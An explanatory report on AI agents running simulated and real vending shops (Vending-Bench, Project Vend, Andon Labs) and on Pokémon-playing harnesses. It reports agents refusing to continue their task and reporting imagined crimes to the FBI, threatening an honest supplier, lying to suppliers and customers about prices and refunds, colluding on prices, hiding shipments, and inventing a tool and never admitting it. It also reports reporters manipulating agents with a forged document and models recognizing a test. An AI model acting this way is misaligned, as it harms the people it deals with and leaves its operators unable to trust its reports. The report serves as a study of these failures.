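Four of the nine models finished with less money than they started with, on average. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average depends on a single good run, since its other four failed within days without a sale.

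The last column is the closest measure here of being stuck. A sale works like a milestone, so an agent is stuck if it has stopped selling even though it could still buy and stock goods. On average, every model stopped selling before the run ended.

The human participant had no prior knowledge of the task and worked through a chat interface for five hours, reaching day 67 with the business still making sales. Sonnet did better on average but sold nothing in its worst run. One session can't show how often people fail at this task. The participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely in any number of attempts, which is probably right but is only a guess about their own play.

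In its best run, Sonnet tracked how many units of each product were left and how many it sold per day, and it noticed that sales rose on weekends, which the human had missed. But when the machine ran low, Sonnet wastefully ordered new goods even though it still had stock in storage.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the FBI

The same model, harness and instructions also produced the most famous failure. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet mistakenly thought its order had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine, which failed. Sonnet also believed the run would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee, so it seemed to be facing a deadline as well as a broken system.

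| Message | What Sonnet did | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | Searched for emergency contacts for a vending machine system failure | Sonnet had tried to stock goods before they arrived |
| 193 | Warned an "Executive Team" that the business was about to collapse | No such team existed, and Sonnet had more than $470 |
| 245 | Announced that it was closing the business, with less than 24 hours to go | A lack of sales could not end the run |
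| 311 | Complained of unauthorized fees after the closure | The business was still open, so the $2 fee continued |
| 359 | Reported an "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI | This was still the daily fee |
| 391 | Refused to continue because "only crimes are occurring" | Sonnet could have paid the fee for another 238 days |

The harness kept prompting Sonnet to continue. Sonnet replied with an imitation police database entry that listed $24 (twelve daily fees) as stolen and $476 as "under attack". It later declared that the business was impossible under the laws of physics, then described its own silence, and finally sent an empty reply at message 1,076.

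Most of these steps make some sense if the previous one is true. If the business is closed, nobody should be charging it a fee. If somebody is taking money without permission, reporting it is reasonable, and if the police are investigating, a request to keep trading is suspicious. Sonnet made a mistake at the start and then reasoned from its own conclusions without checking them.

Sonnet should have used the fee to correct its mistake, because the fee was good evidence that the business was still open. Instead, it treated the closure as certain and explained the fee as theft, then counted each new charge as a further crime. After it stopped using its tools, it could no longer get information that might have corrected the mistake. It received only the harness's reminders, which it classed as interference with a crime scene.

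### Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats to a supplier

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, ordered goods from a supplier called Adrian Everett and checked its storage only once, before they arrived. The goods came later, but Haiku had already concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing.

It then emailed him every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and then shortening the deadline until it was one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund for the order, $154 for 77 days of machine fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. Later it drafted plans for "total nuclear legal intervention", including a small claims case and a press release. By day 124 of its count, it was claiming $54,520.50, about 200 times the price of the order.

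The goods were in storage all this time. Haiku could have found them with one action by checking again, but it instead pursued the supplier, who had already delivered them, and called his replies "deliberately evasive". The unpaid claim grew with every daily fee, and Haiku treated the cost of not selling anything as further proof against him.

Haiku's own emails probably helped to keep the spiral going. Its context window was limited to 30,000 tokens and filled after 32 days on average. By day 77, the delivery notice had probably dropped out of the window but the latest threats were still in it, so Haiku would have seen plenty of text about the fraud and little about the order. This is an inference from how the window works, since nobody has rerun the episode with the threats removed.

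### One mistake with several endings

According to Backlund and Petersson, most of these failures start when the agent assumes too early that an order has arrived. A confirmation email gives an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent tells the sub-agent to stock the goods. If they don't arrive until later in the day, the sub-agent reports an error. The agent could solve the problem by waiting for the arrival email or checking storage again.

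Other models made the same mistake but did not contact the FBI. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could fix the problem. Later, it began writing that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool for this, and it kept failing to call tools for about 1,300 messages, which is a loop rather than a spiral. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

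In its second-shortest run, Sonnet did not understand how to stock the machine and attributed its poor sales to the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors. These steps would be sensible for a business in a bad location, so this kind of spiral is harder to spot than one that ends in threats.

The simulation gives a delivery date without a time, which is somewhat misleading, but the human faced the same ambiguity and kept selling. Misreading a delivery is a small error, and it ruined these runs because the models did so much based on it before checking. They had at least noticed that something was wrong, which Claude had not done outside Mt. Moon.

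The traces don't show how common spirals were, because Backlund and Petersson chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how many runs spiraled, looped or became inactive. Inactivity may well have been more common than spirals. All the models used their tools much less after about day 120, and o3-mini spent long stretches only waiting for the next day.

Financial pressure doesn't seem to explain the quiet failures. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and got stuck waiting from one day to the next. Raising the fee to $5 ended all its runs before day 100.

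### A run that recovered

Some runs recovered after going wrong. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was writing pleas to the harness for something else to do, such as searching for cat videos, and describing "existential dread". The model was answering the same reminder over and over with nothing new to respond to, and its dramatic language is weak evidence of anything beyond that.

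The model then began to write a story about itself in the third person. In the story, it listlessly checked its inbox and found an email it had seen before. This time it noticed from the date that the email had come after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods must have arrived since then. The model told the sub-agent to try again, and some of the goods sold.

Gemini 2.0 Flash went back to evidence from before its conclusion and compared the time of the delivery with the time of the failure, which Sonnet and Haiku never did in their spirals. The story may have helped by giving the model a reason to open its inbox, but that could also have been luck. The recovery took more than 800 of the run's maximum 2,000 messages.

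### Did the models run out of room?

To test whether too much text caused these breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token context window filled up.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
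| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | -24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | -86 |

They argue that if longer input caused the trouble, the models should get worse while the window is filling and then level off. But Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full. The models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the harness gave them. The correlation between the two columns of days is only 0.167, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together and 0 means no linear relationship.

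The low correlation is much less convincing than it looks, because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81. That model's lowest scores are identical to its averages, so its figures may well come from a single run. Five of the other eight models stopped selling two to 15 days after their context windows filled, which suggests that the two events may be related.

A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that full windows cause breakdowns either. Both columns count simulated days, so a model that uses few messages per day will have later dates for both its full window and its breakdown. Averages over nine models can't separate these explanations. Comparing the timing of the two events within each run would be a better test.

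Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with larger windows and used its notes about equally often at each size. This counts against the idea that the agents just needed a larger window. But GPT-4o mini was a weak model with very uneven results, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra text.

The individual cases are the best evidence that a model can break down before its context window is full. Haiku stopped selling after eight days on average, more than three weeks before its window filled. Sonnet's FBI run ended after about 18 days, while its window took an average of 51 days to fill. In both cases the original mistake came early, when the delivery details were probably still in the window.

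The tests don't rule out two other problems. A model can misread an email that is in its context window, as these models did. It can also lose important information once the window is full and old messages drop out. A breakdown 51 days later would fit that explanation, because lost information does harm only when the agent needs it. Notes should protect against this, but only if the agent reads them. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never retrieved it.

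### What changed in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but the run now covers a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms after making an offer. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds.

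The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders, and their instructions make clear that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the benchmark, lists a context limit of 69,000 tokens, more than twice the old one. Because both the task and the harness changed, the scores can't be compared with those from the first version.

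The balances below are averages at the end of the year. Results for the last three models, marked "September 2026", come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model instead of five.

| Model | Average final balance | Margin given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
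| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September 2026) | $14,428 | |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | $10,537 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | $9,235 | |

Epoch AI also lists results for *Vending-Bench 2*, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement. Repeating the runs is expensive, at $810 in fees per simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

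### Whether the spirals are gone

The strongest models no longer seem to collapse as earlier ones did. Andon Labs reports that the top performers keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the first version slowed down.

The scores support this. Fees come to $730 a year, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. If one of a model's five runs had ended at zero, the margin on its average score would be more than a fifth of that average, whether the margin is a standard deviation or a standard error. For the ten models at the top of the leaderboard before the September additions, the margin is at most 19% of the average, so none of them can have had a run that ended with nothing. A run could still have broken down late in a profitable year without it showing in these figures.

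Weaker models are another matter. Grok 4.3 averaged only $35, and an average can't show whether it spiraled or was just bad at business.

Claude Opus 4.8, a recent model, did badly without a meltdown. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". The rewriting looked like a loop, but the agent kept running the business.

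Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", though it still did worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max", it produced about five times as much reasoning, so its context window filled more often and the harness condensed the history more than twice as many times. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result.

This is some evidence that memory matters after all, but more reasoning may also change decisions in other ways. The explanation also doesn't apply to Claude Fable 5, which scored well below Opus 4.7 at every level of effort in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

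Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the company's report on its own tests, rates the model above Opus 4.7 on nearly all measures of ability. But it also finds the model somewhat less robust in several agent settings, including against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Deception by a crooked wholesaler is somewhat different, but both exploit a model's trust in what it reads. Haiku had the opposite problem, trusting its own accusation over anything an honest supplier wrote.

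### Dishonest dealing and suspicion of a test

Much of what Andon Labs now reports is misconduct by agents that are doing well. The business magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had found a low overall rate of misaligned behavior, but that did not rule out misconduct in a year of competitive trading.

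Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a policy. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes ordinary memory errors.

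These agents keep track of their business well enough to tell lies about it that often serve the goal in their instructions, so they are not stuck. A monitor that checks for repeated actions or wild language would miss the lying.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled from the paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup and a customer's complaint was a test question. It bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th.

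Fable 5.2 correctly believed it was in a test, and the test does include dishonest suppliers. As in the older spirals, one belief shaped how the model interpreted almost everything, but it kept trading. Nobody has shown that the suspicion caused the small orders. Opus 4.8 was often aware of the simulation too, yet it fell for the scams.

Avoiding a breakdown is also a low standard for running a business. *AutoVend* (October 2026) is a benchmark in which one agent manages 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Four of the five language models tested did worse than fixed restocking rules.

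## Spirals in real shops and how they ended

In the first version of Vending-Bench, an agent that broke down and stopped using its tools got the same automatic reminder every time. A real shop has customers who complain, staff who notice odd messages, and operators who can change the software. These people might end a spiral early, but they can also mislead the agent.

### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the June 2025 report on the first phase, describes a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. It chose the products, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

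In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund and Petersson explain that they used almost the same code for the shop as for the simulation and had the first version working in about three days. So if breakdowns ended differently in the shop, the most likely reasons are the people around it and the newer model.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of them to sell for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

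Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop kept trading, so Claudius wasn't stuck, but an agent can evidently accept an objection and still go back to its old behavior. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to grant requests.

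### The April identity episode

The first phase also produced a spiral, which began on 31 March 2025 with a mistake about restocking.

| Time | What Claudius did | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, 31 March | Described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs | No such person existed, and a real employee pointed this out |
| After the correction | Threatened to look for other restocking services | The employee had only corrected a mistake |
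| Overnight | Claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace | This is the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons* |
| Morning, 1 April | Promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie | Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything |
| After the objection | Tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff | Its email tool couldn't send real emails |
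| Later | Noticed that it was April Fool's Day and wrote notes about a meeting with security | The meeting never happened |
| After that | Told employees that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke | Nobody had, but Claudius went back to running the shop |

The early steps resemble Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI. Claudius could have dropped the claim about Sarah after the first correction, but it made even less plausible claims instead. The second objection was harder to answer because it concerned what Claudius was, and Claudius reacted by contacting security.

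The episode seems to have ended because the date gave Claudius a way to explain its behavior without defending the claim that it was a person. The employees may have helped by making that claim hard to maintain, but they had not persuaded Claudius to drop it before it noticed the date.

Claudius corrected itself only in a weak sense. It stopped claiming to be a person but came to believe, also falsely, that someone had modified it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had recovered in the simulation by checking the date of a delivery email, whereas Claudius checked no such record and invented a meeting to support its explanation. The explanation happened to be harmless because it let Claudius return to work. On another day of the year, Claudius would have needed a different one, and it was already treating the matter as a security problem.

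Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It says parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was actually talking to people through Slack. An inconsistency like this might have contributed.

### A manager built on the same model

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase, covers a shop that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now track customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, browse websites, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. It also had instructions to check costs and delivery times before answering requests for new products. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

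Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. It also thinks a separate agent for custom clothing and other merchandise worked well because its job was clearly distinct from Claudius's. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, so we can't tell from the sales figures how much each change helped.

The least successful addition was a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to make Claudius give more weight to profit. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour denied over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, replacing much of what the shop had stopped giving away in discounts.

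Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour would start out strict but make an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. The Pokémon critic showed a similar limitation when it endorsed Claude's false belief about Mt. Moon.

Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been messaging each other all night. In one exchange, Seymour announced "eternal transcendence" and celebrated almost 13 hours of work that had supposedly brought in $527 and an "infinite pipeline" of business. Claudius replied with what it called the ultimate final response, which listed the same achievements.

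This was a spiral because the messages had less and less to do with the shop. They mainly wasted tokens. There may have been few customers at night, but the agents could have compared suppliers or stopped messaging.

Petersson thinks that after a few hours the agents' context windows contain mostly their own messages. Their behavior then, in his view, drifts back towards that of the helpful assistants they were trained to be, regardless of any instructions about profit. This hypothesis fits the timing, because a customer's request would have given the agents something else to respond to. Anthropic links the exchanges to a "spiritual bliss" pattern it had already described in its report on Claude 4, so the shop was probably not the cause.

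The agents kept the habit until Anthropic eventually curbed it with more forceful instructions. According to Backlund, newer Sonnet models later divided the work better, with Seymour running new projects and Claudius handling daily requests. They still got in each other's way. Seymour once ordered Claudius not to buy something, but Claudius was already checking out and didn't read the message until it had finished.

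### The payment crisis

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents running them used six different models and had served more than 500 people. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened.

The report's clearest spiral began when customers wanted refunds and Andon Labs staff, who handled them by hand, were slow to reply. A manager agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 recorded that the task was blocked and that nobody had answered for more than 30 minutes. It then described a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the total destruction of its business, and created many useless notes and tasks in similar language.

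Unlike the FBI report, this spiral started from a real problem, since the refunds were on hold. The agent wrongly treated half an hour of silence as permanent, when it could have told customers to expect a delay or worked on other orders. A reply from the staff would have solved the original problem, but the alarming notes would have remained for the agent to read again later. Andon Labs does not report how the crisis ended.

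Andon Labs found that many models use more extreme language as they interact with themselves or with other models, and that in the worst cases they stop using their tools efficiently. The agents wrote consistently less professionally to one another than to customers. Messages from customers may have kept the agents closer to ordinary business, or the agents may simply write more formally to people.

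Staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not all the agents' reasoning and messages to one another, so other language models checked those in short overlapping sections. The people who might have objected were least likely to see the conversations where the language escalated most.

### Bad bargains

Most of the trouble in real shops came from agents making bad decisions or letting customers talk them into something. People stopped many of these decisions before they cost much money.

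| Case | What the agent did | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Hour | Offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 | After a question about its finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled orders | Andon Labs |
| Cheap laptops | Agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each because of customers posing as an Andon Labs employee | No order went through, because a person still had to complete each purchase | Andon Labs |
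| Onion contract | Prepared to fix a price for onions to be bought in January | An employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts | Anthropic |
| Shoplifting | Offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer | Another employee explained that it could not hire anyone and that the wage was illegally low | Anthropic |
| Naming vote | Announced that an employee had been elected CEO, when the vote was about the manager agent's name | The people overseeing the project took back control | Anthropic |

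These agents could still do business and usually changed course after one good objection, so they were not stuck. An agent in a spiral is more likely to explain the objection away. Because these agents agreed so readily, they were easy to exploit but also easy to correct. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped to balance the constant requests for favors.

Agents could also explain away objections when they were not in a spiral. An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to fill shopping carts on Amazon. The script did not exist, but when he doubted the claim, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. After he threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, the agent offered to stop using the script but never admitted inventing it.

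People can also give an agent false beliefs. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a machine in their newsroom, and the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. Among other tricks, they forged a document in which the board suspended all sales for profit. Seymour discussed the document with Claudius and then accepted it.

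### A store, a café and four radio stations

In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of businesses open to the public. According to Fortune (2026), each business has a lead agent that directs others handling purchasing, customers and logistics, while people do the physical work. The San Francisco store, Andon Market, sells goods including games, tote bags and books about AI. Its main failing was over-ordering, as Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

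The store's agent, Luna, later fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and acted only after a person reminded it.

The café in Stockholm had more serious memory problems. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. If so, the problem resembles the loops in Pokémon, where a model would repeat a search it had forgotten.

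The staff could see what Mona had forgotten. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They could stop a particular plan by objecting, but preventing repeat orders would require a reliable record of what the café already had.

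*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue. This doesn't prove that Mona is stuck, since a human manager might not make the same café profitable either. Repeated orders for things already on the shelf would be better evidence.

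Andon Labs also had Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each run a radio station for six months, with the same instructions and $20 to start. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes the results as ranging from competent to unhinged. Differences between the models probably explain some of this range, but each model ran only one station, so chance could explain some of it too.

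### What a real shop adds to the simulation

Contact with others is not enough to correct an agent. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku's supplier answered its accusations, but Haiku dismissed the replies as evasive. In the real shop, an employee told Claudius that Sarah did not exist, but this did not correct it at first either.

Real customers also make new requests, such as for a drink, which give an agent something to do that doesn't depend on its false belief. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got nothing comparable in its FBI run. A lack of new requests may also explain why the overnight exchanges went on for so long, although nobody has compared how the same agents behave with and without customers.

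Besides objecting, operators can rewrite instructions, cancel orders and refuse to carry out a purchase, so a spiral does less damage even if the agent never understands its mistake. These interventions also make it hard to tell how long a spiral would have lasted without them. The simulated runs continued for hundreds of messages because nobody was there to stop them.

A fairer comparison would add a simulated employee to Vending-Bench who tells the agent about its mistake at a fixed point. Some runs could include only that correction and others only a new customer request, to test which is more effective at ending a spiral.

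## What each part of a harness does

Many parts of a harness exist because a model once failed at something. When an agent made a mistake in a real shop, people could cancel an order or argue with it, but the operators of the Pokémon streams mostly changed the harness instead. If a model kept walking into walls, they could mark the walls, and if it got lost, they could give it a map.

A harness's description doesn't always make clear how much the harness helps the model. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze studied nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and concluded that "vision-only" is mostly a marketing term. Some harnesses that supposedly relied on the screen also read coordinates and a map number from the game's memory at every step. One never sent the model a screenshot. Just one of the nine relied on screenshots alone, and it kept no memory and stopped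 after 100 steps.

### Reading the screen for the model

The most basic help a harness gives the model is text copied from the game's memory, including the character's exact position, the team's hit points and the words of any open conversation. This way, the model doesn't have to read small numbers and letters from a picture. Even Hershey's stripped-down public harness provides this text.

Zhang's harness for Gemini also labeled each tile with a type, such as ground, grass, water, arrow tile or a tree that CUT removes. It marked all warps, which are tiles such as doors or ladders that take the character to another map.

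During one part of the game, Zhang removed the screenshots, and Gemini played about as well as before. Google concludes that most of the model's performance didn't depend on what it saw. Google gives no figures for this test, but the result is plausible because the text already contained most of what a player needs from the screen. Gemini's win is therefore poor evidence of how well it sees.

Claude's harness marked which tiles on the screen the character could walk on. These marks prevent many collisions, but they don't identify objects. The anonymous experimenter who ran Claude, Gemini and o3 on one harness colored every impassable tile red and told the models that buildings are large red objects. Claude and Gemini still sometimes mistook open ground for a building and walked up and down looking for its door. Marks can also mislead a model, as the "not navigable" label on the Rocket Hideout's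 arrow tiles may have done to Opus 4.5.

### A map that fills in

The Game Boy screen shows an area ten tiles wide and nine tiles high. Many caves and buildings are several times larger, so players have to combine what they saw on many screens to know where they are.

Zhang's harness kept a text map for Gemini. Whenever the model explored a tile, the harness added the tile's coordinates and type to the map and counted how often the character had been there. Unexplored tiles stayed hidden. Viewers could see the map as a picture above the game, but Gemini received only the text version.

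The map also served as part of Gemini's memory. It remained intact whenever the harness replaced the history with a summary, and Gemini couldn't delete it by mistake, the way Claude had deleted its notes on Mt. Moon. The visit counts showed Gemini how often it had returned to the same places, which a model otherwise loses track of when its history is replaced.

An automatic map is of little use until the agent has explored, so Zhang instructed Gemini to explore. Some later harnesses included instructions to explore almost everything before doing anything else. This wastes steps in dead ends, but it makes the search depend less on the model's beliefs. An agent that looks for unexplored tiles will eventually reach the far end of a room, even if it believes the exit is elsewhere. Claude, by contrast, once searched for days without walking the last ten tiles to an entrance.

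An agent doesn't necessarily learn how a puzzle works by exploring, though. It could have a complete map of the Pokémon Mansion and still not know which switch opens which barrier.

Map markers let the model label a place with its own text, such as a door it can't open yet. They can work better than ordinary notes because the harness can show the text whenever the place comes into view, so the model doesn't have to look it up.

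In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang defends the map by pointing out that people build mental maps as they play, which language models couldn't yet do by themselves. He accepts that others may consider the map cheating.

### How far the navigation tools could reach

Claude's navigation tool was ordinary code that could only find routes to tiles on the screen, at most four or five tiles away horizontally or vertically. To reach a door 30 tiles away, Claude had to pick at least six destinations. If a wall was in the way, some of those destinations had to lead away from the door, and Claude found it hard to plan such detours.

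Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route across the whole explored part of a map, often working from more than 100,000 tokens of text. Google reports that it found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150.

The pathfinder imitated a search algorithm in its reasoning. In breadth-first search, for example, it would mark every tile one move from the start, then every tile two moves away, and so on until it reached the destination. Tracing the marks back to the start gives a shortest route. Google says Zhang's instructions left the choice of algorithm open, but a description on the stream specified breadth-first search.

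Claude's tool was probably more reliable over its short range, since code doesn't lose track of a search halfway through. The pathfinder's performance depended on the model running it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple routes on the same harness.

Gemini was not allowed to use the pathfinder on unexplored tiles, so it had to get through each new area without it the first time. One viewer estimated that on a return visit, Gemini could probably cross in one or two steps a maze that would take Claude all day. Crossing quickly also helps an agent keep track of its goal, because after a day in a maze its original plan may no longer be in its context.

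### Claude's and Gemini's harnesses compared

The table compares the two harnesses as they were in the spring of 2025, with Gemini's in its finished form.

| Part | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the game's memory | Position, money, badges, items and team | Similar facts, plus tile types and warps |
| Tiles on the screen | Walkable tiles marked | Each tile labeled by type |
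| Map beyond the screen | None, apart from Claude's own notes | Text map that filled in with exploration and counted visits |
| Navigation | Code that found routes to tiles on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that planned routes across explored areas |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | Another copy of Gemini with instructions for these puzzles |
| Written notes | Yes | No, only summaries and a list of goals |
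| Review by a second model call | After each summary | Every 25 steps, with suggestions for what to do next |

Gemini had more help with seeing and navigating, the tasks both models did worst. Claude had the better note-taking tool, but its notes could contain false beliefs, whereas Gemini's map came directly from the game.

The reviewing copy of Gemini also wrote a "Walkthrough" of what to do next. The advice came from its training, so it was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang considered giving Gemini a walkthrough from an outside source but decided this would be unfair.

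Both harnesses later lost some of these parts. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, by the time Opus 4.7 won, Claude's harness no longer had the critic, the hints about what things on the screen looked like, or as much general advice. Hershey had also relaxed limits on notes and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes, and added the zoom and screenshot tools.

Gemini's harness changed more. In the run that finished Blue in about March 2026, the model had no automatic map, no built-in helpers for routes or boulders, and no data on which tiles it could walk on. It could write Python programs to find its own routes. Such a program removes much the same difficulty as a pathfinder supplied by the operator, but the model has to identify the need for one and write it correctly.

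### How Zhang changed the harness during the first run

Zhang began streaming on 28 March 2025 and changed the harness as Gemini ran into problems. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "human-in-the-loop" refinement and credits it with making Gemini the first AI system to finish Pokémon Blue, the fan-made Yellow Legacy on hard mode, and Crystal without losing a battle.

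Gemini kept getting lost in the maze of arrow tiles in the Rocket Hideout. Zhang first instructed it to stay on the third basement floor and solve the maze, but it left the floor anyway. On 14 April, he added the pathfinder, and Gemini used it to solve the maze.

Zhang added the boulder specialist later, when Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road but was making slow progress on the other two. The specialist was another copy of the model, given a description of how boulders move and what a solution should look like. It could solve some complex puzzles in one attempt. This saved time, but the two earlier solutions suggest that Gemini might have got through the cave without the specialist.

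Each specialist could concentrate on one puzzle, while the main model also had to think about its team, its goals and its recent failures. Gemini wrote most of the instructions for both specialists, but Zhang still had to decide that a specialist was needed, a decision that a stuck agent often can't make.

He also adjusted the main instructions to discourage Gemini from planning routes across several floors, because he noticed it was starting to hallucinate when it did. Other advice was as specific as a reminder to use SURF when a long route crossed water. The Decoder reports that he sometimes also corrected glitches.

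Zhang says he never gave specific hints apart from the clue about the elevator key. The order to stay on one floor of the Hideout comes close to one, although it only specified where Gemini should keep trying, not how to get through.

### The two completions

Zhang used the finished harness for the whole second run.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
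| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | May |
| Harness | Changed during the run | Fixed |
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 |
| Steps | 106,505 | 36,801 |
| Average time per step | 27 seconds | 40 seconds |

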